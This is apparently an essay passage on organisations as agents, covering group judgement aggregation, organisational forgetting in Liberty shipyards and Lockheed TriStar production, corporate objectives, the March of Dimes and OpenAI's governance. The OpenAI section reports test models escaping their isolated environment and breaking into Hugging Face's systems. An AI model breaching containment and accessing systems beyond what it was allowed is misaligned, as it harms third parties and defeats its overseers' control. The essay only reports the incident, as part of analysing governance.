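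Some groups avoid the problem by delegation. One person or a small committee decides what the group thinks, at least when the members' votes conflict. This gives up anonymity, because some people's judgements count for more. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly work this way, in that directors are responsible for keeping the body's views coherent and shareholders can revolt if the directors do it badly. Delegation is quick, but the group's model is only as good as the information that reaches the people in charge.

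A group can also give up completeness and accept a judgement only when a large majority supports it. The required majority is more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members, where $k$ is the size of the largest set of judgements that conflict only when someone holds them all at once. The workers' conflict involves four judgements, so they would need more than three quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. They would agree to keep the pay rise and have no collective view on anything else. List suggests that this approach may suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council. But it lets a small minority block any judgement, so it would hardly suit a company that had to price a contract by Friday.

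Another rule, which Gabriella Pigozzi adapted from computer science, chooses the consistent set of judgements that differs least from the members' own. Accepting all three premises and buying the measure would mean two disagreements with each worker, or six in total. Adopting any one worker's answers would mean only four, and no consistent set has fewer. The company would therefore keep the pay rise and overrule a majority on one premise. The three workers' sets are tied, so it would also need a way to choose which premise to reject.

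Sometimes a group needs none of these procedures because its members' opinions fit together. Suppose five managers can sit in a row so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all to one side of those who say "no". Any majority must then include the manager in the middle, so the majority's views are the same as that manager's, and are consistent if that manager's are. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern but isn't guaranteed to, so a group that relies on it has given up universal domain.

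Pettit favours a procedure with feedback, which he calls a straw vote. The group votes on each issue as it comes up and checks the result against its earlier votes. If there is a conflict, the members identify the smallest set of votes that produces it and discuss whether to revise the new vote or an old one. They may also ask a committee to do the checking, or to propose a few consistent packages for everyone to vote on. This lets the members reconsider the facts instead of following a mechanical rule. But if nobody is willing to change a vote, the group fails to form a view, and Pettit accepts that it might have to dissolve.

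### Overruling the majority

Pettit argues from the dilemma that a group's view has to be partly independent of its members' views. When the majority judgements conflict, he says, a consistent group "has to endorse a proposition that a majority rejects", and the members' votes don't determine which one. The members therefore have to construct the group's view, because they can't find it by adding up what each of them thinks.

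This is slightly too strong, because a group that demands unanimity can leave a question open rather than endorse something the majority rejects. The argument also applies only when there is a conflict, so a board whose members think alike may go for years without overruling a majority. But a company can't leave many questions open if it has to act on the answers, and it can't count on its directors always agreeing. An organisation that keeps a full and consistent model over a long period will probably have to depart from its members' majority view sometimes.

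Turnover makes the need for some independence clearer. Suppose Worker 3 retires and the replacement agrees with Worker 2 that the danger isn't serious. A fresh vote would now go two to one the other way, and the company's view of the danger would change although nobody had learned anything new about the wiring. A model is supposed to change when the evidence does. A retirement has much less effect if the company has recorded its earlier judgement and the reasons for it, and reopens the question only when there is new evidence. Pettit requires that this kind of updating survive changes of personnel, though a mistaken judgement may survive them too.

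### From a consistent view to a mind

A consistent group view isn't enough to show that the group has a mind of its own. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the discursive dilemma can't establish this without a separate argument that we need to treat the group as a thinker at all.

One possibility is that the best explanations of social events require group minds. Roth points out that no such theory is as well established as the theories of physics, and that there are rival explanations based on individuals pursuing their own ends. The other possibility is the practical one that people who want their group to achieve something find they have to keep its judgements consistent, as a political party must if it doesn't want voters to laugh at it.

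The practical argument looks weaker when we ask why members go along with the group. Suppose the workers' company follows the premise-based procedure and buys the safety measure. Worker 1 gives up a pay rise for a device that Worker 1 thinks is useless. If this is irrational, then Worker 1's point of view is a poor basis for arguing that group consistency is a practical necessity. If it's rational because Worker 1 wants the company to stick to an agreed procedure, then Worker 1's own aims explain the sacrifice. The gap between the individual and the group, which was supposed to be evidence for a separate mind, becomes much smaller.

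Roth also asks what happens after the group has decided. A person who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has normally settled the matter by Saturday morning. Pettit holds that members always choose whether to act for the group or for themselves. But if the member carrying out a group's decision treats it as an open question, the group doesn't seem to have settled anything. Roth suggests that members would have to act on the group's decisions as directly as on their own earlier ones. He doesn't claim that this rescues the argument, and says he is "not yet convinced" that groups have minds.

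These objections damage the inference from the dilemma to a group mind, but they matter less for whether a company has a model in the sense the persistence criterion uses. When the company records that the danger is serious, the purchasing clerk orders the guard, and the clerk wouldn't have ordered it if the record had been different. This is true whatever Worker 1's motives are, and whether or not the company's judgement is anything more than its members' attitudes.

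### Accounts, files, forecasts and routines

A group can check a new vote against its old ones only if it can remember them. Much of an organisation's memory is in writing. A bakery's accounts contain what it sold last Easter, and its files show which flour supplier delivered late and why the owner once stopped making rye bread. Its forecast for next Easter combines those records with assumptions about prices and the weather. After Easter, the staff can compare actual sales with the forecast and correct the assumptions. Files can also bring together facts that no single employee knows, which is why courts have had to consider what a company as a whole can know.

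Routines preserve knowledge that may not be written down. The bakers might always rest the dough for an extra twenty minutes in winter because somebody discovered long ago that it rose badly otherwise. The current staff can follow this routine without knowing why, so the knowledge survives when people leave, but nobody will know to change the routine after the bakery installs better heating.

So some forgetting is desirable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental from purposeful forgetting and says either can help or harm. If the bakery stops using its 2015 price list, it loses information but its model improves.

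Information can also become useless without anyone deleting it. In *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, a case study of knowledge loss among the Air Force's civilian employees, Lee (2024) states that workers in organisations that have lost knowledge spend as much as 25% of the day looking for information. The figure illustrates how an organisation can keep extensive records that its workers struggle to use, but it is an upper limit and doesn't measure how much knowledge is lost when a particular person leaves.

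### Measuring what a factory knows

It's difficult to measure how much an organisation knows, but in manufacturing, labour hours are a fairly good indirect measure. A factory that knows more about building ships should need fewer hours to build one. This measures practical knowledge of how actions lead to results, which is only part of a firm's model and doesn't include, for example, its understanding of its customers.

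In 1936, T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a manufacturer built more of them. Economists usually write this *learning curve* as

$$L = A E^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the labour needed for one unit, $E$ is the firm's experience, $A$ is the labour needed when experience equals one unit, and $b$ measures how fast the firm learns. On the traditional version of the curve, labour falls by 20% each time experience doubles, which makes $b$ about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth takes 64,000.

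The simplest version counts every unit ever built as experience, so a ship from ten years ago counts for as much as one from last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers can let experience shrink:

$$E_{t+1} = (1-d)E_t + q_t.$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of units built in month $t$, and $d$ is the share of experience that the firm loses each month.

### The wartime shipyards

During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel called the Liberty ship. Because many yards built nearly the same ship, their records are useful for studying how organisations learn. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) modelled each yard's output as depending partly on its accumulated knowledge, and tested whether older production contributed less to that knowledge than recent production. They found that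 knowledge gained from production depreciated rapidly, so a yard's total past output greatly overstated how much knowledge it still had.

Argote and colleagues found no significant effect from hiring and firing. If that's right, much of the loss came from something other than workers leaving, though the finding doesn't show what it was.

Researchers dispute how fast the yards forgot. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, who puts the 1990 estimate at 15% to 25% a month and says that Peter Thompson later reduced it to between 3% and 6%. The following table shows how widely the consequences of these rates differ for a yard that builds nothing for a year and then starts again, assuming the traditional 20% learning curve.

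| Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year | Extra labour for the next ship |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 12% |
| 6% | 48% | 27% |
| 15% | 14% | 87% |
| 25% | 3% | 204% |

Hidalgo says that Thompson's rates imply that a yard loses half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only for rates near the top of the range. The table also shows that a yard that has lost half its experience needs only about a quarter more labour, because a yard learns the most from the early units on its learning curve and relearns fastest from them.

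Thompson's own summary is more sceptical than Hidalgo's. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. The resulting estimates of the rate of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones and "may well be zero".

The yards may also have learned less in the first place than it appeared. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that much of its large increase in output per worker went along with more capital equipment per worker and lower quality. Ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. A yard that builds faster because it has bought new cranes and accepted worse hulls has improved its model of shipbuilding much less than you would infer from its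 labour figures. If managers later insist on better hulls, each ship will take more hours to build, and the yard could appear to have forgotten what it knew.

### The Lockheed TriStar

The best evidence that organisations forget may come from the production of a passenger jet, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) obtained Lockheed's records of the direct labour hours for each of the 250 TriStars it built between 1970 and 1984.

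Production was unusually erratic, ranging from 4 to 42 aircraft a year, which made it useful for research. Most earlier studies had used military aircraft, which manufacturers tend to build at a steady pace. With steady production, a firm that learns at 20% and forgets nothing can look the same as one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. The two firms should behave differently when production slows down and speeds up again.

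At first the TriStar followed a normal learning curve. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 labour hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then began to rise, and they reached a new peak with the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. The traditional learning curve predicts that this aircraft would take about 14% fewer hours than the 112th.

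Benkard considered several other explanations for the peak in hours per aircraft. A strike in the last three months of 1977 is an unlikely cause, because Lockheed was building very few aircraft at the time and the peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered. Simple economies of scale don't fit either, since higher output went with lower labour requirements in the first half of the programme and with higher ones in the second.

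Forgetting fits this pattern better. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell, often couldn't get the same people back when orders recovered, and had to train new ones. A union agreement made the disruption worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs when these opened up and to displace junior workers during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, and as a result many of the workers who had stayed were learning unfamiliar tasks.

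Lockheed also introduced a new version of the aircraft in 1978, with a shorter fuselage, fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard found that experience with earlier versions carried over only partly to new ones. So some of the rise in labour hours came from a change in the task rather than from lost knowledge.

The TriStar data support the claim that the organisation forgot, but they can't show whether its workers did. A riveter may have forgotten a technique between one aircraft and the next, since a single assembly could take up to four weeks, or may have remembered it but moved to another job. Lockheed loses the use of the technique in both cases, but better written instructions might help more in the first, and a different seniority agreement in the second.

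### How long a firm's knowledge lasts

Other factories seem to lose much less knowledge. In *Learning by Doing in a Multiproduct Manufacturing Environment*, Egelman, Epple and colleagues studied a leading manufacturer of high-technology components, using ten years of weekly production and personnel data, surveys of managers and engineers, and extensive observation. Production suffered when the line handled very different products or more variations for individual buyers, but they found no evidence that knowledge depreciated. The team included both Argote and Epple, who had found rapid depreciation in the shipyards.

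*Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, a study of production inside a firm, offers a reason for the disagreement. It finds that researchers can get large but spurious rates of forgetting when their data omit other things that affect productivity. A change of product or a batch of poor materials raises the labour bill, and if the model leaves these out, the increase will look like lost knowledge. Thompson's shipyard results support this, since the estimated forgetting shrank when better records became available. The highest rates, of 15% or more a month, are therefore hard to believe for firms in general.

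The TriStar result could still be right. Benkard notes that workers in labour-intensive industries learn mainly by repeating their tasks, while in chemical processing and semiconductors engineers improve the process itself through many small adjustments. The second kind of knowledge probably lasts longer, because a machine's settings don't change when its operator resigns. A firm whose workers hold most of its knowledge will be more vulnerable to layoffs than one that has built it into equipment and procedures. The shipyard evidence gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because hiring and firing had no significant effect there, though those yards may have forgotten very little to begin with.

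The type of disturbance also matters. A company might lose little knowledge through ordinary retirements, because the remaining staff train each newcomer, but a great deal if it closes a production line for a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Is forgetting a problem* discusses the possibility that a recession erodes firms' institutional memory by slowing production. Productivity could then stay low for some time after demand recovers.

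A firm can also maintain its level of knowledge even if everything it learns gradually fades. Suppose a manufacturer builds two aircraft a month and loses 5% of its experience each month. Its experience will level off at the equivalent of 40 aircraft, when the monthly loss equals the two aircraft it adds. After ten years it will have built 240 aircraft but have the practical knowledge of a firm that has built 40 and forgotten nothing. By then most of the original workers may have left, yet the next aircraft will take about as many hours as the last one. The firm keeps its model by continually relearning it, and will begin to lose it if orders stop.

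## What an organisation aims at, and whether the aim lasts

A manufacturer can sell its factory and invest in hotels while retaining the knowledge of exactly how to build aircraft. Whether it has kept its objective is a separate question from whether it has kept its knowledge, and a harder one, because people use "the company's objective" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "objective"

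A hypothetical company runs forty care homes. Its charter, the founding document it files with the state, gives its purpose as providing good care for elderly people. Its directors have a legal duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Each home's manager gets a bonus for keeping at least 95% of the beds full. But the aim that best explains the company's conduct is growth. It has bought three homes a year for ten years, including several that it forecast would lose money, and it has never sold one.

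Suppose one home has ten empty beds and too few nurses. Good care would mean leaving the beds empty until the company can hire more nurses, but the bonus gives the manager a reason to fill them this week. The directors' duty permits either choice, because a full home earns more now, but a scandal could cost more later. If a rival offers a high price for the home, selling it would benefit the shareholders, but judging by its record, the company will probably refuse.

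The persistence criterion applies to the aim behind the company's conduct, and that aim shows in what the company corrects. If a bad inspection report is filed and ignored, but head office calls the same afternoon when occupancy falls, the company is aiming to keep occupancy up. The charter, the duty and the bonus matter to the extent that they influence what people at the company correct.

A published target may have little influence. In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) studied more than 700 firms. They compared how emissions changed at firms whose carbon targets an outside body had certified as ambitious enough for the Paris climate agreement and at similar firms with no such target. Some early adopters improved after four or five years, but the targets had no consistent effect overall. Firms that already ranked in the best 20% or 25%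 on emissions cut them faster after adopting a target, while the worst performers didn't improve. Most of the firms with targets had adopted them in 2020 or 2021, so it may be too early to see the full effect, but announcing a target is still weak evidence that a firm will act on it.

### What the law requires of directors

Courts have tried to settle what a company is for, most famously in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). In 1916, the Ford Motor Company had a large cash surplus. Henry Ford, its president and majority shareholder, stopped paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned an enormous new plant. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of industry. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of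 the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million.

However, the same judges overturned a lower court's attempt to stop Ford from building the plant, remarking that judges are not business experts. So the court stated an objective in strong terms but left managers to decide almost everything about how to pursue it.

Courts in the United States now express this deference through the *business judgment rule*. They presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut the presumption will normally lose, even if the decision turned out badly. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that the team was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games. Its president, Philip Wrigley, allegedly thought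 baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court refused to intervene, partly because the neighbourhood's decline might eventually hurt the team.

Directors can defend almost any generous or eccentric policy in this way, as long as they don't openly reject profit. The directors who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, came close to doing so. In 2010, a Delaware court cancelled a measure they had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they had defended it as protecting the site's public-service culture. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while having regard to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

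A *benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to some public good. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, introduced its version, the public benefit corporation, in 2013. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit that the charter names. If the care-home company converted to this form, its directors could spend more on nurses with less fear of a lawsuit, but the residents couldn't sue them for spending too little. Only shareholders who hold enough of the shares, generally at least 2%, can sue over how the directors strike this balance. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, their decision satisfies the law unless no sensible person would approve it.

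The law rules out some aims, such as enriching the directors at the shareholders' expense, but leaves many others open. Two companies with identical charters and legal duties can pursue quite different aims for decades without either breaking the law.

### Two explanations of one price cut

Conduct is also ambiguous evidence of an organisation's aim. Ford said that his cheap cars would spread the benefits of industry. But the Dodge brothers had begun making their own cars in 1914, and Ford deprived a rival of money by stopping the special dividends. Lower prices and a bigger plant may also have been a good long-term investment for every shareholder, including the Dodges.

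An imaginary firm makes umbrellas at a cost of £5 each, in a market where customers buy 4,000 a week. The firm never changes its price by more than £1 at a time.

| Price | Umbrellas sold per week | Market share | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 1,000 | 25% | £5,000 |
| £9 | 1,200 | 30% | £4,800 |
| £8 | 1,400 | 35% | £4,200 |

The firm cuts its price from £10 to £9. Perhaps it is competently seeking the largest market share it can get while still making at least £4,500 a week. It meets that condition at £9 but wouldn't at £8.

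Or perhaps it is seeking profit but miscalculates. Using the same accurate sales forecast, it works out that 200 extra sales with a margin of £4 each will bring in another £800 a week. It leaves out that its 1,000 existing customers will now each pay £1 less, so its profit falls by £200 a week.

Watching the firm for longer may help. If it wants market share, it should stay at £9. If it wants profit, it might notice that profit has fallen and go back to £10, or repeat its mistake and cut the price to £8. But if it stays at £9, someone could still argue that it wants profit and is slow to learn.

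Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some ambiguity of this kind will always remain. They write about inferring what people want, but nothing in the proof depends on the agent being human. Let $\pi$ be the agent's *policy*, which specifies what it would do in every possible situation. Let $R$ be its objective, which gives each action in each situation a score. The planner $p$ turns an objective into a policy, and includes whatever errors and biases the agent has. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is then any pair of planner and objective for which

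$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any objective, some planner makes the equation true, namely the one that produces $\pi$ whatever objective it receives. So even someone who knew what the umbrella firm would do in every conceivable market couldn't work out its objective from that knowledge alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could output the explanation. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation $(p, R)$ gives the agent the opposite objective and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever objective it receives, so the two reversals cancel out. The umbrella firm would then be trying to lose market share and failing every time, and the program for this explanation is barely longer than the program for the original.

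Some silly explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. The firm might have no objective and a planner that just produces its policy, or its objective might award one point for doing whatever it does anyway. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. These contain almost nothing else, whereas the sensible explanation also has to describe exactly how the firm miscalculates. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition.

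### Assumptions that narrow it down

People often agree about each other's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that they share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. For companies, it is sensible to assume that a firm will usually correct an expensive mistake that it makes every week and can see in its accounts. On that assumption, an umbrella firm that keeps its price at £9 for three years probably isn't trying to maximise profit. The assumption is less helpful for rare decisions, such as mergers, because firms get little practice at them.

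Companies also leave more evidence of their reasoning than most people do. If the umbrella firm's pricing spreadsheet has a column for market share and a minimum profit of £4,500, that strongly favours the first explanation. The theorem leaves out such evidence about the planner because it deals only with the policy. An analyst still has to assume that the spreadsheet was used to set the price and that nobody wrote it afterwards to justify the decision.

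Pettit suggests that a more direct way to learn a group's aims is to listen to the people with authority to speak for it. He takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that members can authorise a spokesperson whose words give the group a purpose rather than describe one it already had. On this view, when Henry Ford announced that the company would employ more men, doing so became one of its aims.

This works only if the members act on what the spokesperson tells them. Pettit's spokesperson also gives members their instructions, or sets the routines they follow. The chair of the care-home company gives speeches about kindness, but the bonus scheme is about beds. Both come from people with authority to direct the staff, so the company has in effect given two answers. The managers' conduct shows which one they have accepted.

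A company may also have less of an aim than any of these explanations suggest. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argues that organisations act unreflectively most of the time, and that people in them construct problems, threats and successes to justify what the organisation is doing. If so, the explanation with no objective is sometimes close to the truth. The care-home company may buy three homes a year because its acquisitions department has enough staff to buy three. One test is what happens after a year in which it buys none. If the directors demand an explanation and increase the budget, growth is probably an objective, but if nobody reacts, the buying was probably a habit.

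### The foundation that ran out of polio

When an institution achieves its stated aim, we have an unusually good chance to find out what else it was aiming at. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. It had 3,100 local chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small donations. It paid for patients' care and for Jonas Salk's research on a vaccine.

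According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), when Salk began developing the vaccine in 1951, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors and said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He hired Melvin Glasser to think about the foundation's future. In 1954, Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public for the foundation, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested that the foundation could take on another cause if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers.

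Glasser wrote 28 criteria for choosing a new problem. It had to threaten people in every region and social class, because the organisation depended on small gifts. He found 16 areas of urgent need. Old age was a huge public health concern, but O'Connor thought that it wouldn't interest the chapters and that it offered no clear direction for research. Mental illness offered volunteers too little to do. Arthritis and birth defects affected children, could cripple them, and called for rehabilitation much like that for polio.

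The Salk vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. In July 1958, O'Connor announced that the foundation would become a "flexible force" against disease and would add arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work on polio. Donations had peaked at over $64 million in 1954, and the broader mission did not stop their decline. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. In 1964, the foundation gave up its arthritis programme to a reorganised rival and concentrated on birth defects. In 1965, its annual campaign brought in more than the year before for the first time in a decade. The foundation still exists as the March of Dimes.

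Sociologists call this *goal succession*, the replacement of an achieved goal with a new one. The case became famous partly through *The Volunteers*, a book by the Columbia researcher David Sills, published in 1957, after the vaccine but before O'Connor's announcement. Engage Journal's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes Sills's study of the foundation's volunteers and the question the foundation eventually faced of what happens to their energy and devotion once their job is done.

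One interpretation is that the foundation's real aim had always been to survive. O'Connor and his colleagues started looking for a new cause years before they had finished with the old one, and they rejected some serious needs because they didn't suit the foundation's way of raising money. O'Connor said it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to discontinue an organisation with such experience and talent, an argument that doesn't depend on any particular disease.

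But a foundation that aimed only to survive wouldn't have hurried to eliminate the disease its funding depended on. It could have gone on funding iron lungs and leg braces indefinitely. During its financial crisis it committed money to build a research institute for Salk. It later handed its arthritis work to a competitor, although that also helped the foundation by making its own cause easier to explain.

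The founding mission mentioned only polio, which counts against the idea that the foundation had a deeper aim, such as protecting children from crippling disease. An analyst who wrote down the objective in 1950, before anyone had a reason to redescribe it, would most likely have written "defeat polio". The foundation's early research grants, which covered viruses, cell biology and the nervous system, give some support to a broader description, but that research was also useful against polio. The most plausible account is that the aim did change, and that O'Connor and his colleagues chose the new aim from among those that would let the organisation continue. The need to survive still left them a choice, since many other causes could have kept the chapters busy.

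### OpenAI and the need for money

The polio foundation changed its aim because it had succeeded. A more common threat to a mission is that it becomes expensive, as has happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company is valued at $852 billion and plans to sell shares to the public to raise more cash.

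OpenAI's stated purpose has changed a little. Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed that the company used to describe its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), a tax filing that its chief executive signed that November, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without "safely" or the phrase about financial return. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that the aim has changed, because OpenAI's published charter has contained nearly the same sentence as the filing since 2018.

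The directors' duty is more informative, because two state officials negotiated over it. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) reviewed the restructuring to prevent the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. These terms specify the objective much more precisely than Delaware's ordinary rule about balancing interests, but only for safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions those are.

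The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It paused some training in August and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings isn't public.

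The committee's independence is also in doubt. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, notes that all but two of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the second of those two in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for doing so.

The nonprofit's spending is so far only weak evidence of what it aims at. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.02% of them. But it started the year with only about $14 million, and nearly all its new wealth is shares and rights to shares in the company.

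Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked a court to decide whether the company had betrayed its original purpose. As Fortune (2026) reports, the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on that question.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. It concludes that all three ultimately put money before mission when the two conflict. If that's right, a company's legal form makes little difference to its aim, at least when it needs as much capital as these companies do. The two delays at OpenAI are evidence against the strongest version of this conclusion. They would be stronger evidence if we knew how much revenue OpenAI lost by them, because a company that cared only about profit would also delay a model that seemed likely to cause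 an expensive disaster. As with the umbrella firm, a cautious decision may come from a different objective or from a better planner.

### Is survival the real aim?

There is some truth in the idea, suggested by cases like these, that every institution's real objective is to survive. The people who run an institution usually have jobs, friends and reputations there, and they can nearly always find a reason to carry on. The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation's national officials agreed to merge with the polio foundation, but their local chapters voted to stay separate. The chapters cited differences in structure and methods, though a merger might well have raised more money for arthritis.

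But an institution that tries to survive need not have survival as its final aim. A hospital has to stay open to treat patients, so it will protect its budget whether its managers care about patients or only about the hospital's survival. The two aims lead to different actions only when the institution could serve its purpose better by closing, and some institutions do close. Freedom to Marry, an American group that campaigned for same-sex marriage, achieved its goal with a Supreme Court ruling in June 2015 and shut down early the next year. It had experienced staff and a list of donors, as the polio foundation did, and could have moved on to another civil rights cause. Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the businessman Chuck Feeney, decided to spend everything it had, gave away about $8 billion, and dissolved in 2020.

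Organisations that close when their work is finished may be less rare than they look, because they are soon forgotten, while the March of Dimes still asks for donations. Starbuck also observes that nearly all organisations eventually disappear, which is evidence against the claim that they all try to survive. The claim can't be rescued by saying that they all want to survive but are mostly bad at it, because the same excuse would let us call the umbrella firm profit-seeking even though it never learns, and attribute any aim to any organisation.

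## How an organisation turns aims into decisions

An organisation that understands its market and has a settled aim still needs some way of choosing what to do. The kitchen robot needs only a few lines of code for this. In a company, forty people may help draft, amend and sign a proposal, and the last person to sign may know the least about it. It isn't obvious whether such a company has a planner of its own or only employs people who plan.

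### French's decision structure

In 1979, the philosopher Peter French gave what is probably the best-known argument that a company makes its own decisions. He held that every company has a *corporate internal decision structure*, made up of an organisation chart and a set of *recognition rules*. The chart shows the posts in the company, who reports to whom and who has a say in what. People use the recognition rules to tell whether a decision is the company's own or only that of the individuals who made it. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as how many directors must attend a meeting. Others concern policy, and under these a decision counts as the company's when it carries out the company's established aims.

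Suppose the plant in the newspaper headline has lost money for three years. In March, its accountant reports the third loss. The head of the division asks her staff to compare closing the plant, selling it and cutting its hours, and then proposes closure. Following the chart, she sends her proposal to the finance director, who checks the figures, and to the lawyers, who put the cost of redundancies at £9 million. Under company rules, the board must make any decision costing more than £5 million. In June, seven of the nine directors meet, and five vote for closure. The chief executive passes on the instruction, the personnel department sends out notices, and by December the plant is empty.

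We can describe all of this as a series of actions by individuals, but French argues that the recognition rules allow a further description. Five people raised their hands, and because they did so as directors, at a properly called meeting and in line with company policy, the company decided to close the plant. The personnel staff rely on this description when they send the notices. They wouldn't have sent them if the same five people had agreed on closure over dinner.

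French also separated the company's reasons from those of its directors. His example was an oil company whose board votes on joining a uranium cartel. By the time the directors vote, they have many reports from lower levels of the company, and French thought that each writer's personal motives would be diluted by everyone else's contributions. Similarly, if a board votes to close a plant, one director may vote in favour to please the chairman, but the company's reason is the one given in its policy and papers, that the plant loses money.

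This dilution isn't guaranteed. If the chairman picked the accountants and told them what to find, the company could follow its chart and rules perfectly while the chairman did all the planning. Recognition rules establish whose decision something *counts as*, which matters a great deal when a court has to find a company's intent, but whether the company has a planner depends on what produced the decision.

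French used his theory to distinguish companies from crowds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), he thought that organised groups share three features: mechanisms for choosing a course of action rationally, stricter standards of conduct for members than the wider community has, and defined roles that give individuals certain powers. A lynch mob normally has none of these. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, objects that the difference is at best one of degree and that applying French's criterion requires a further, pragmatic judgement. This is a problem for French, who wanted a sharp line between groups that are moral persons and groups that aren't, but less of a problem for the persistence criterion, which is already graded. For example, a mob whose ringleader assigns tasks has a planner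 of sorts, but only until the ringleader leaves.

### Can a company borrow its planner?

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, writing about the forms AI systems might take, point out that the parts of an agent can come from different places. A patient following a doctor's treatment plan supplies the goal of getting well and swallows the pills, while the doctor supplies the knowledge and the planning. Similarly, they describe the legal entity of a publicly traded firm as a *passive actor* that comes with a goal, which they take to be maximising shareholder value. The board works out what would serve that goal, drawing partly on what employees tell it, and the firm then takes the formal action, such as appointing a chief executive.

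On this picture, the legal entity plans nothing, but it differs from the patient, who was already a person with goals before meeting the doctor. Without its directors, managers and staff, a company is just the shell company, which scored zero for both its model and its planner, so there is no agent there to borrow a planner. The working organisation, which includes the board, is a better candidate for agency than the entry in the companies register.

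A company can still end up using another organisation's planner, as the state bank would if the ministry chose its borrowers. But a consultancy that draws up the plan to close the plant is working as part of the company's own planner if the company's managers chose it, told it what the company wanted and are free to reject the plan. Whether planners count as the company's own depends on who appoints them, who can replace them and whose objective their plans serve.

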